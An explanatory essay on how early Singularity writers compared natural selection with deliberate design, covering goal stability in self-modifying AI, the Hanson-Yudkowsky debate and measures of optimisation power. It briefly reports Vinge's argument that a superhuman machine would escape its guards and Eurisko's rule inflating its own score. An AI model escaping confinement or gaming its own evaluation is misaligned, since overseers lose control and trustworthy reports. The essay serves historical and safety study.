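# Evolution and intelligence as optimisation processes: the comparison in early Singularity debates about goal stability

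## What was being compared, and what is goal stability?

Between the early 1990s and about 2008, a small group of writers on future technology compared two ways of producing complicated things that work: natural selection, which gave rise to eyes, wings and brains, and deliberate design by an intelligent agent, such as an engineer. They wanted to know what would happen once a machine could do the designing, and above all once it could redesign itself. They expected this to bring on the Singularity, which *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) defined as the transition in history marked by "the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence". They concluded from the comparison that machine intelligence could improve much faster than anything that had evolved, and that an AI that changed itself deliberately could keep its goals, whereas nobody could count on an evolved AI to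 do so.

### Two ways to improve a wing

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. It requires only variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. In a population of birds, for example, wings vary slightly in length, partly because of copying errors in genes. Chicks inherit much of this variation, so long-winged parents tend to have long-winged young. If longer wings reduce the energy needed to fly, long-winged birds will on average raise more chicks, and the next generation will contain more long-winged birds.

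A small difference in the number of surviving young is enough to make a rare trait common. Suppose that one bird in ten has the longer wing, that chicks take after their parents, and that long-winged birds leave 10% more surviving young than the others. The ratio of long-winged birds to others starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, reaching 9 to 1 after about 46 generations.

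None of these steps depends on what will happen later. Copying errors arise whether or not they will help (this is blind variation), and a variant spreads or dwindles according to its effect on the birds that carry it now. As Yudkowsky put it, "if a future event has no immediate consequence, it doesn't exist". For example, a heavier shoulder bone might allow much better flight in combination with a second mutation, which may turn up in a thousand generations. Until then the bone only uses extra energy, so birds that have it leave fewer young, and it will probably vanish before the second mutation arrives.

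An engineer who wants an aircraft to land more slowly works differently from natural selection. She has a goal and a model of how air flows over a wing. She uses the model to predict the likely result of each change she could make, and builds only the wings whose predicted behaviour she likes, so most of the bad ones are never built. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that this debate starts from, made the same distinction between natural selection, where the world "acts as its own simulator", and people, who run their what-ifs in their heads.

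Prediction also lets the engineer accept a loss now for a gain later. She can fit a wing that is too heavy for this year's engine because she knows a stronger engine is coming. She can also test the wing by itself in a wind tunnel, whereas natural selection tests a bird's wing only as part of the whole bird. Yudkowsky gave the example that selection cannot compare ten livers in one body, only ten whole people.

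He called the engineer's kind of thinking goal-oriented cognition. Such a mind has an image of the world as it is and an image of the world as it should be, and it chooses the actions it predicts will lead from one to the other. Its choices therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its goal. In his example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Foresight can be mistaken, and real engineers often fall back on trial and error. They differ from the birds because a prediction, right or wrong, comes before the change.

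### What the two have in common

An optimisation process is any process that reliably reaches outcomes that rank high on some criterion and would be very rare by chance. Evolution and human design are both examples, since each can produce a wing that flies far better than almost any other arrangement of the same material.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that around 2002 he still thought of evolution and intelligence as a pair of opposites. He then tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that narrowed the range of possible events through a physical effect, without a mind or an evolving population. This third case let him generalise, and he came to see all three as processes that squeeze "the future into a narrow region of the possible". (He warned that he was no longer sure of the order of these events, or of the years.) He had partly expressed this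 idea in 2001, when he used the thermostat as his simplest example of goal-oriented behaviour. A thermostat that switches on the heating at 72 degrees and the cooling at 74 will bring a room to about 73 from many starting temperatures, without any thinking.

The definition leaves open whether anybody wants the outcome. For natural selection, the criterion is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, the success of an organism's genes in spreading through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Biologists use it to describe what successful variants have in common, but nobody holds it as an aim that evolution is meant to achieve. The engineer, however, has her criterion in mind and can compare it with a drawing.

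It is less clear how well the term fits people. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader called Roko objected that his own mind did not work in the way the post described. Yudkowsky replied that he did not regard people as expected utility maximisers either, meaning agents who always take the action with the best average result on one fixed scale of value. The engineer in the example is therefore somewhat idealised.

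### Goals, and machines that change themselves

Slow landings matter to the engineer because they make it likelier that passengers arrive alive. In the vocabulary of *Creating Friendly AI*, the passengers' survival is a supergoal, which an agent wants for itself, and the slow landing is a subgoal, which it wants because it expects it to serve a supergoal. Yudkowsky gave the relation in numbers. Let an outcome A be worth 14.81 to an agent, and let an event E have an 83% chance of leading to A. All else being equal, E is then worth

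0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29.

If the worth of A drops to 10.06, the worth of E drops to 8.35. The agent does not have to decide anything about E, because E has no value of its own. E's worth also drops if the agent learns that E is less likely to lead to A. The agent therefore gains and loses subgoals as the world changes and its beliefs improve, even when its supergoals stay the same.

A system has goal stability if its *ultimate* goals stay the same while its design and abilities change. For example, an engineer who replaces wing flaps with a better device has kept her ultimate goal. She would have lost it if she began to care about flaps for their own sake and fitted them even where they endangered the passengers.

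People seldom have to worry about this in their work, because designing a wing barely changes the designer. But a seed AI, an AI intended to understand and improve its own design, would change itself as it worked. People hoped or feared that such a system would enter recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes it better at achieving the next. A program does this if it rewrites its own design methods and so gets better at rewriting them, but not if it only designs better wings. The idea was older than the debate. Vinge quoted a passage from the 1960s in which the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines.

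### Three things that can stay the same

Saying that a process or system "keeps its goal" can mean several things, and people arguing about evolution and AI have often shifted from one meaning to another.

Goal stability can mean that a process keeps applying the same criterion. For as long as there has been life, heritable traits have spread when their bearers left more descendants, even as changes in prey, predators and weather altered which wings did well. No mechanism protects this regularity, and none is needed, because it follows from variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. A pigeon breeder who selects the fastest birds every year also applies a constant criterion, but hers is less secure because she may change her mind or sell the loft.

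Goal stability can also mean that a product shares the criterion of the process that made it, though very often it doesn't. A pigeon breeder selects for speed, but her pigeons want to get home to food and a mate. Natural selection produced human brains, yet people want company, sex and good meals far more than they want copies of their genes, and many use contraceptives. Yudkowsky invented a species, the "tailbird", that shows how a preference can persist when it no longer tracks what first made it useful. Hens that like bright tails do well at first, because healthy males have brighter tails. Then a mutation gives a sickly male a very bright tail. The hens still choose him, because they like brightness itself rather than health or descendants. A hen that ignored tails would now do worse, since her dull-tailed sons would attract few mates.

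Deliberate design can also produce a gap of this kind. Suppose the engineer wants safe landings and hands the work to a design program, but the goal she writes into it is a low landing speed in her simulator. The program's goal then differs from hers.

Finally, it can mean that an agent keeps its own goals when it changes itself. The definition of goal stability strictly applies only in this sense. Birds do not face this problem because they do not redesign their brains. A person considering a drug that will alter what she cares about faces a mild form of it. A seed AI would face it every time it seriously revised its own code.

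A goal can be stable and still be the wrong goal. The design program in the example might revise itself a thousand times and still have low landing speeds in the simulator as its only goal. Friendly AI is the Singularity Institute's term for an AI whose goals benefit people and continue to do so as it improves. Building one therefore requires both that the makers give the system the right goal and that the system keep it.

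Given this distinction, the fact that people do not pursue genetic fitness shows only that a process can fail to pass on its criterion. It does not show that an agent which already has a goal, and can foresee the effects of changing itself, will lose that goal, because no human ancestor ever had fitness as a goal and then lost it. Nor does the constancy of selection over billions of years guarantee anything about the aims of the creatures it produces. Either conclusion may be true, but it needs a further argument. Yudkowsky's case against directed evolution, in which a designer breeds programs or AIs by repeatedly mutating them and selecting those that do best on a chosen test, falls between these categories. He feared that a goal present in the first AI of a lineage would gradually be lost in its descendants, even if no AI in the lineage ever altered itself.

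### The people and the places

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The people who took up the subject mostly discussed it by email. Many belonged to the Extropians list, a forum for people who hoped technology would lift the ordinary limits on human life and ability, which ran from the early 1990s under the Extropy Institute. In September 1998 the list held a long discussion of Vinge's idea, and a selection of fifteen posts survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge took part, as did the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen that month.

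Yudkowsky soon wanted something more practical. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a separate list for "Singularitarians" and passed on complaints that the parent list had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. Another list, SL4, followed in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about the future. The list was moderated, and *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described it as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by an early member, the main subject was artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, but some members were never convinced.

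In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission in those years was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute, now called MIRI, says its original aim was to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than humans. *Creating Friendly AI* came out in June 2001. By 2008 the discussion had moved to the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about how suddenly a self-improving AI could pull ahead of everyone else. The institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

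### Why the comparison mattered to them

If an AI rewrites itself, the program running after a thousand revisions will not be the one its makers tested and released. Its speed, methods and knowledge will all have changed, and it may be too capable for them to correct. Their intentions can survive only through its goals. No such machine existed to study, so people reasoned from the two sources of complex design they knew, evolution and intelligence. Whether they expected the goals to last depended heavily on which of the two they thought self-revision would resemble.

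In 2001, Yudkowsky still recommended Friendly AI as something one should do just to be sure. He later came to think more was at stake, judging that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing by turning everything within its reach into general-purpose tools: "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, also provided one small piece of evidence. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, that could modify other heuristics, including those that did the modifying. The program scored each rule's worth, and one rule's score rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat's team could not at first see why, but then found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture. Lenat fixed this by moving a small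 part of the code to where the rest of the program could not alter it. Yudkowsky, who regarded Eurisko as the first attempt at a seed AI, thought this would probably work in the early stages of any such system. He did not think it could last, because a mature AI would eventually have good reason to improve its goal system too, and would then need to tell an improvement from a catastrophe before making the change.

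## How did early Singularity writers rank evolution against intelligence?

The earliest writers in this debate ranked evolution and intelligence mainly by speed. Vinge thought that people could solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out actions in their imagination first. For example, a band of people who move to a colder country can sew warmer clothes before winter, while a population of deer may need hundreds of generations to grow thicker coats. Vinge expected that a machine that ran such simulations much faster than a brain would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals. Developments that others expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably arrive within a century.

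The step from selection to people is a change of method, since only people predict, but the step from people to the machine in this passage is only a change of speed. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely ran fast "weakly superhuman". The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler believed that people could confine a superhuman machine and still use its results safely. Vinge replied that even a weakly superhuman machine would escape, because if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have years to plan. But he knew that speed might not be enough, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight.

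Vinge also described how the runaway might not happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers up to ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. His forecast therefore depended on machines taking over the design of machines.

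The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more willing to call evolution intelligent. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (Kurzweil, 1990) has a section titled "Evolution as an Intelligent Process". In 1999 he put evolution's IQ only infinitesimally above zero, where zero stands for arbitrary behaviour. He scored it so low because it had taken billions of years to design its millions of species, including one with a human brain. Kurzweil thought it fair that most intelligence tests have a time limit, since a good plan for escaping a predator is little use if it takes an hour to work out. Given enough time, he thought, even intelligence barely above zero was sufficient to produce everything alive.

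He used this to answer whether an intelligence can create something more intelligent than itself. Evolution had done so when it produced people, and he expected people to do so with machines, in thousands of years rather than the billions evolution had needed. The human case shows that a weak designer can produce a stronger one. It is little evidence of how soon the stronger one will do the same, because it is the only case we know of and it took most of the Earth's history.

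Kurzweil's mark also depends heavily on the length of a generation. He granted that viruses, which can reproduce in minutes or hours, sometimes defeat medicine. He also granted that evolutionary algorithms (programs that simulate selection to solve a problem) work well because computers speed the process up a million times or more. A fast enough computer would therefore make up for evolution's weakness if slowness were its only one.

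### Five genes for an eye

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, ranked evolution slightly lower still. He called it the degenerate case of design and testing "where intelligence equals zero". His main reason was that selection cannot build something whose parts are useful only together, unless each part first provides some other advantage. This limit would hold however quickly the generations passed.

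He imagined a simplified species in which five separate genes supply the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurs in 20% of the population, independently of the others, the chance that an individual has all five is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or 1 in 3,125. Everyone else has some useless collection of parts, so selection almost never meets a working eye that it could favour.

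The rare animal with a complete eye would also have trouble passing it on, because sexual reproduction would usually break up the combination of genes in the next generation. If offspring take each gene from either parent with equal probability, and the mate is an ordinary member of the population with a 0.2 chance of carrying each eye gene, then an offspring inherits a given eye gene with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. It inherits all five with a probability of 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%.

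Yudkowsky argued that eyes had to evolve in a certain order. A patch of light-sensitive cells is useful by itself because it lets an animal detect a passing shadow, so the genes for it can spread until nearly every member of the species has them. A gene that improves the patch will then almost always occur in an animal that already has one. In the five-gene example, if four of the genes have reached 99% and the fifth is still at 20%, about one animal in five has the whole set, which is common enough for selection to act on. He concluded that complicated organs must be nearly universal within a species, and that the differences between individuals are slight by comparison.

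A designer can ignore this order. An engineer building a camera designs the lens, shutter and sensor to work together and assembles them on the same day.

The genetic code provides a real case. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and there are 64 possible codons for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Many codons therefore duplicate one another, and a spare one could in principle stand for a new amino acid and make new proteins possible. But any change to the meaning of a codon alters every protein whose gene contains it. To avoid ruin, Yudkowsky argued, a complex organism would need millions of compensating changes across its DNA at the same moment. A programmer faced with the same problem would run a search-and-replace. (Very small genomes can manage a change of this kind. The mitochondria in human cells, whose own DNA describes only thirteen proteins, read a few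 codons differently from the rest of the cell.)

Yudkowsky ranked intelligence above evolution at some tasks but not all. He thought evolution was very good at accumulating small improvements to an existing arrangement, but bad at rearranging it. He believed it had probably put more design work into the simpler parts of the brain over time than any reasonably sized team of programmers could match. He warned people who wanted to tidy up the human design that they would probably leave out something important.

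He expected programmers to approach general intelligence from the opposite direction to evolution. Evolution could reach it only after the necessary parts had evolved for other purposes, so our ancestors had elaborate eyes, muscles and instincts long before they could reason about any subject. Programmers could begin with crude parts that already formed a whole mind, however stupid, and then use what intelligence it had to help build the rest.

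His figures for speed have a weakness that he partly acknowledged. Over about five million years, he wrote, the human line's prefrontal capacity grew sixfold relative to that of other primates. Computing power that doubled every 18 months would grow sixfold in

log₂ 6 × 1.5 = 3.9 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares brain tissue with computer hardware. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended more on software, and a sixfold increase in hardware does not make a program six times as intelligent, whether the increase takes four years or five million.

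### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky argued that neither biological evolution nor human culture had been improving itself in the sense that mattered, although both seem to have sped up over time. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and a content base, which is the stock of things the improver works on.

In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly the same, but each addition to the content base makes further additions easier. Human knowledge grows this way. Someone who knows algebra can learn calculus, and calculus makes mechanics easier, so discoveries come faster and faster even though human brains have hardly changed since people first lived in cities. He described the evolution of our ancestors as a similar process, in which language and larger brains made further changes in that direction more valuable while mutation and selection worked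 as they always had.

In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the content base make the improver more intelligent. A seed AI would be such a process, because its own methods of design would be part of what it redesigned. If it found a better way to notice errors in programs, it could use that method to check its own error-finding code. Yudkowsky claimed that no known natural process had worked like this.

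In 2002 he cautioned that a seed AI would not necessarily improve quickly. It would start with very little intelligence, so its programmers would do nearly all the improving for a long time. He described several stages of development and illustrated the lowest with the optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Running a compiler on its own code produces a version that does the same job in less time but has the same fixed list of techniques, so once it has applied them everywhere it cannot improve itself further.

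At a higher stage, the AI might make many useful changes but still depend on its programmers for every change that made it smarter. Only an AI at the highest stage would regularly make changes that let it think of improvements it could not have thought of before. Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement was "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

He also warned against predicting a seed AI's growth curve from human history. Culture grew exponentially because the human brain, an already powerful force, acted on it steadily. A seed AI would apply a force that began weak and then changed, so its growth might be slower than exponential at first and faster later. The comparison with culture therefore can't be used to predict a date or a speed.

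### After the third case

Yudkowsky stopped treating evolution and intelligence as opposites when he found a third case in the device from his unfinished story. *My Naturalistic Awakening* explains that the device was supposed to rely on a physical effect that guaranteed an event C. B, which was necessary for C, therefore had to happen too, and so did A, which led to B.

The device made him suspicious of the word "goal". People who hear that an intelligent machine has a goal tend to imagine somebody who wants something, and then to expect that it will reflect on whether the goal is wise. Nobody expects that of a physical effect that merely makes one outcome happen. Yudkowsky came to think of intelligence as work done on the future, and he could now ask of evolution, a human engineer and an AI how much of that work each did. (He later proposed to express the amount, optimisation power, in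 bits.)

Emil Gilliam, a reader of the 2002 paper, noticed that although Yudkowsky placed AI firmly on the side of deliberate design, the levels of organisation he proposed for it were those of the human mind, which evolution had produced. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for people to understand while they were building it. By 2008 he regarded this as an excuse, and compared it to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers because one does not understand flight.

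Yudkowsky still ranked human intelligence far above natural selection, and it still annoyed him when people called both processes "evolutionary". In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post of June 2008, he said that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design.

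The ranking did not include other animals' brains. Yudkowsky thought only human brains could both produce a wide range of things and pass on what they had learned for later people to add to. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build what the other does. What a cat learns is lost when it dies.

### The improver that never changes

The June 2008 post *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* also extends the argument about weak self-improvement to the whole history of life. It separates what a process improves, which Yudkowsky called the object level, from the process itself, the meta level. In biology, cats and butterflies are on the object level, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is on the meta level. New species make further new species possible, as flowering plants did for bees, but they very rarely alter the cycle.

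In a few exceptional cases, such as the appearance of cells, DNA and sex, evolution changed the way selection itself operates. Biologists divide the history of life around these events. Yudkowsky thought their importance showed how poor the original process had been, since a good programmer would think of something like shuffling the genes of two parents within the first ten minutes.

He said much the same about people. Science and writing changed how people use their brains and shaped history, but he thought their effect on the brain itself was shallow. People tend to give all the credit to the rule of testing ideas by experiment and forget the brain that follows it, even though chimpanzees would make no progress with the same rule.

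An AI that could rewrite itself completely would have no fixed improver of this kind. Its machine code would stay the same at first, and the laws of physics always would, but neither designs anything. Yudkowsky compared evolution and science to a traveller who jumps from island to island and finds that good islands lie close to better ones. The traveller speeds up because of the map but always jumps with the same legs, whereas the AI could improve its legs.

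In his November 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave a simpler example. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, a graph of its position over time is a straight line. If the wheelbarrow's speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already covered, the graph is an exponential curve.

The picture does not specify how strongly progress feeds back into speed. If the wheelbarrow starts at the 1-metre mark at a speed of 1 metre per minute, its later position depends heavily on the rule that connects speed to position.

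| Speed, in metres per minute | Position after 5 minutes |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 6 metres |
| The square root of the position | About 12 metres |
| Equal to the position | About 148 metres |
| The square of the position | No finite answer: it passes every mark within the first minute |

The last three wheelbarrows all improve their own speed, so none has a fixed improver. One of them does only twice as well as the labourer after five minutes. Yudkowsky expected a similar split with AI, with a nearly flat curve below some threshold and a steep rise above it. He could not derive the threshold's position from the history of life, and he said the comparison was good at best for qualitative predictions.

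It is also doubtful that the improver in human history was constant, because the number of brains grew even if each brain stayed the same. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky granted that farming had supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, who could together invent more even if they were poorly fed. Human inventions therefore increased humanity's total capacity to invent long before anyone could rewrite a brain.

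### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson tested the argument against an earlier attempt to build tools that improve tools. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims to have found tools so good at improving one another that it can work on them in secret and then take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

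The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he led a team that tried to do it. In 1968, the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that he would take over the world, but he understood what computers were good for well before other people did, and his skilled team worked on exactly the loop Hanson described.

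The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would be an exception.

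Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how quickly a competitor's output changed the competitor itself. Engelbart's mouse made a programmer's work easier but did not change the programmer's brain. This difference is real but answers only half the objection. An AI that can alter itself still has to find the thousands of small insights, and it can do without the large community only if it can produce them itself.

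Hanson also tried to derive a prediction from the fixed-improver argument. He reasoned that if changes to the improver matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection itself and with human culture. Smaller jumps should have followed cells, sex, writing and science, and everything else should have mattered much less.

Hanson did not find the pattern that Yudkowsky's view implied. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them involved the kind of change that Yudkowsky had named as important, though Hanson admitted that the record was poor. The economic evidence was better, and it showed that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by a similar proportion. Yudkowsky's view seemed to require a much larger increase from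 the first.

Hanson also doubted that writing had caused the rise of farming, or that scientific thinking had caused the industrial revolution. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farming. He thought it more plausible that people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which became possible only when the economy was large and dense enough.

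Yudkowsky replied that he had never intended such a prediction, and that he had not thought of farming when listing major innovations. He was interested in how fast useful information accumulated, and population growth could be a bad guide to that. He imagined a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy. The new wolves would replace the old ones, but a fixed supply of prey would feed only about 91% as many of them. The population would therefore shrink even though evolution had improved the wolf.

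To assess the effect of sex on evolution, he would have measured how long a new adaptation took to replace an old one, or how much genetic information a species could maintain against harmful mutations. Neither is easy to see in fossils. He added that biologists had long failed to agree on a measure of evolutionary progress. They tend to call the liver fluke a simple animal, though it changes form repeatedly as it passes through a snail, a blade of grass and a sheep during its life.

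The wolf example is sound, and it shows that population cannot measure design. But the defence also weakens Yudkowsky's case, as Hanson had pointed out in June. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change to the improver to cause an acceleration if past changes had not lined up with past accelerations. Yudkowsky could protect his theory from the historical record only by giving up much of the support the record might have provided. That left him with only the mechanism, the claim that a better designer of designers will produce better designers.

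Hanson forecast, based on sudden accelerations in the past, that the economy would come to double in size every month or so after the next great innovation. Yudkowsky objected that this forecast was the same whatever the innovation was. He would guess a doubling time of about seven years if it were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he thought one month far too slow for an AI that could rewrite itself. Hanson replied that he had meant an average over all the possibilities, and did not claim that growth would be independent of which innovation came next.

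Hanson also argued, without relying on history, that an AI might have full access to its own workings but lack the wisdom to use it well. Yudkowsky accepted this for a weak AI, which he thought would be as helpless as a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Beyond that stage, Hanson expected improvement to come from many sources and spread among competitors, while Yudkowsky thought one system could cross the threshold for effective self-improvement and leave the rest behind.

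### How much each improvement returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to define the debate more precisely. He now described the central question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment: if a system uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence, how much further improvement does that make possible?

Eliezer Yudkowsky began with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. In the Chicago reactor, k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the physicist Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down.

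The reaction was slow only because it could not grow without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out after a delay. Yudkowsky wrote that with the same k and no need to wait for the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on both the return from each round of improvement and the time each round takes. A system that rewrites its software or rents more computers can start the next round almost at once, but one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for it to be built. He cautioned that atoms are not intelligent and said he did not mean the reactor as evidence about AI.

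He described three broad possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, because each further gain takes far more effort than the last. Suppose that w units of work improve an AI by the natural logarithm of w, so that 1,000 units produce a gain of 6.908. If the AI adds this gain to its original effort, the gain rises only to ln(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing, however many the AI attempts.

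In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AIs take over a growing share of the world's work, and growth speeds up gradually because any single AI contributes much less than the billions of people and machines around it. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Yudkowsky himself defended the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, so one AI can pull far ahead before others can respond.

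His main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. If each step in intelligence required ten times as much design work as the last, he argued, evolution should have taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It had not, and a roughly steady process of selection had kept producing large gains in what our ancestors could do. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote.

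The comparison depends on an assumption about what evolution had been selecting for. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that it was not selecting for technological ability. Ancestral apes left more descendants by finding food, avoiding predators and dealing with one another, and almost none of them benefited from a talent for engineering. Their brains could therefore have been much worse at technology than their size and complexity allowed. Once some change made tools and shared knowledge very useful, large improvements would have been easy to make, and selection could then have made them quickly.

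Unlike evolution, AI developers test their systems on useful work at every stage and pick the versions that do it well. They should therefore find the easy improvements along the way, leaving fewer for a sudden leap near the human level. On this view, the human record shows how quickly an ability can grow when selection has neglected it for millions of years, so Yudkowsky cannot use it to estimate the returns on improving an ability that developers have worked on from the start.

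## Can the power of evolution and of intelligence be measured on one scale?

Anyone who claims that one process does more design work than another needs a unit of design work. Yudkowsky proposed one in October 2008, in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*. List every outcome that could have occurred, and rank them from worst to best by the goal or criterion in question. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. The smaller this fraction, the smaller the target that the process has hit. Optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction:

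optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

Suppose an engineer can choose among 1,000 wings and ranks them by how slowly they let an aircraft land. If she chooses the best one, the fraction of wings at least as good is 1 in 1,000, and the score is 9.97 bits. The 125th best wing scores 3 bits, because 125 is an eighth of 1,000. A wing from the middle of the list scores 1 bit, so even a wing chosen at random usually scores above zero.

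Each further bit halves the target, and the bits for independent choices add. If the engineer finds the best of 1,000 wings and the best of 1,000 engines, she has hit a target of one in a million, which is about 20 bits. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because real targets are very small. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

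A process can also reach a high score by trying many options. Someone who tries a million random pairs of wing and engine will probably find one about as good as the engineer's. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as the number of bits alone. In a post the next day, he explained efficiency as optimisation power divided by the resources used. "Cross-domain" means that the ability must extend to many kinds of problem, so a program that can only play chess would not qualify, however well it plays. By this definition, natural selection can score an enormous number of bits and still have very little intelligence, because it uses millions of years and countless lives to do so.

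In a comment on the first post, Robin Hanson said it was unclear how this differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Dividing by resources is a partial answer, since a rich person who buys a good result has spent a lot of money. But time, energy, money and lives have no common unit, and the ranking of two processes may depend on which one is the divisor.

Even with a single resource, the measured efficiency of a process depends on how hard its target is. Random guessing needs about 1,000 guesses to hit a 10-bit target and about a million to hit a 20-bit target. That is 0.01 bits per guess for the first and 0.00002 for the second, so the same method appears 500 times less efficient on the harder problem. The ratio can be used to compare two processes that aim at the same target, but it isn't a fixed property of either process.

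### Which outcomes, and whose ranking?

The score depends heavily on what would have happened without the process. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents this explicitly as a default distribution over outcomes. If the engineer's 1,000 wings are sketches by her students, the best one scores 10 bits. If they come from experienced designers and one in eight is just as good, the same wing scores 3 bits. Compared with random arrangements of the same aluminium, its score would be enormous.

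Yudkowsky knew about this problem. He pointed out that people give little credit for a solution that is obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. He thought this partly explained why many people said AI had made no progress. They measured progress from the level of an unintelligent person, which the programs of the time had not reached.

The choice of ranking matters just as much. A wing that ranks first for slow landing may rank 500th for lightness, which lowers its score from 10 bits to 1. If we can choose the ranking after seeing the outcome, any outcome can get the top score. For example, if we flip a coin 30 times and then declare the resulting sequence to be the goal, the flips appear to have hit a target of about one in a billion. *Defining optimization* lists this among the difficult cases that any good definition has to handle.

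Yudkowsky answered that a ranking is justified only if it helps us make predictions. Telling someone what a process aims at and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what it does later. The coin fails this test because naming its sequence takes 30 bits and doesn't make the next 30 flips any easier to predict.

Genetic fitness passes the test in many cases. A biologist who adds an antibiotic to a dish of bacteria can predict that resistant ones will take over. "Better eyes" does much worse, because fish in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes. Measured by eyesight, selection did worse than nothing in those caves, though it may have achieved a good deal of optimisation when measured by fitness.

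The measure also doesn't reflect how hard an outcome is to find. One reader asked Yudkowsky to compare a landscape with a single hill to one with many. The highest points in the two landscapes may be equally rare, but a climber who always walks uphill will reach the highest point in the first and probably miss it in the second. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question of effort, which depends on who is searching, and that he was only measuring the size of the target. This is reasonable for a definition, but it leaves out much of what separates evolution from engineering. For example, Yudkowsky's five-gene eye may score the same number of bits as an organ that can improve in small steps.

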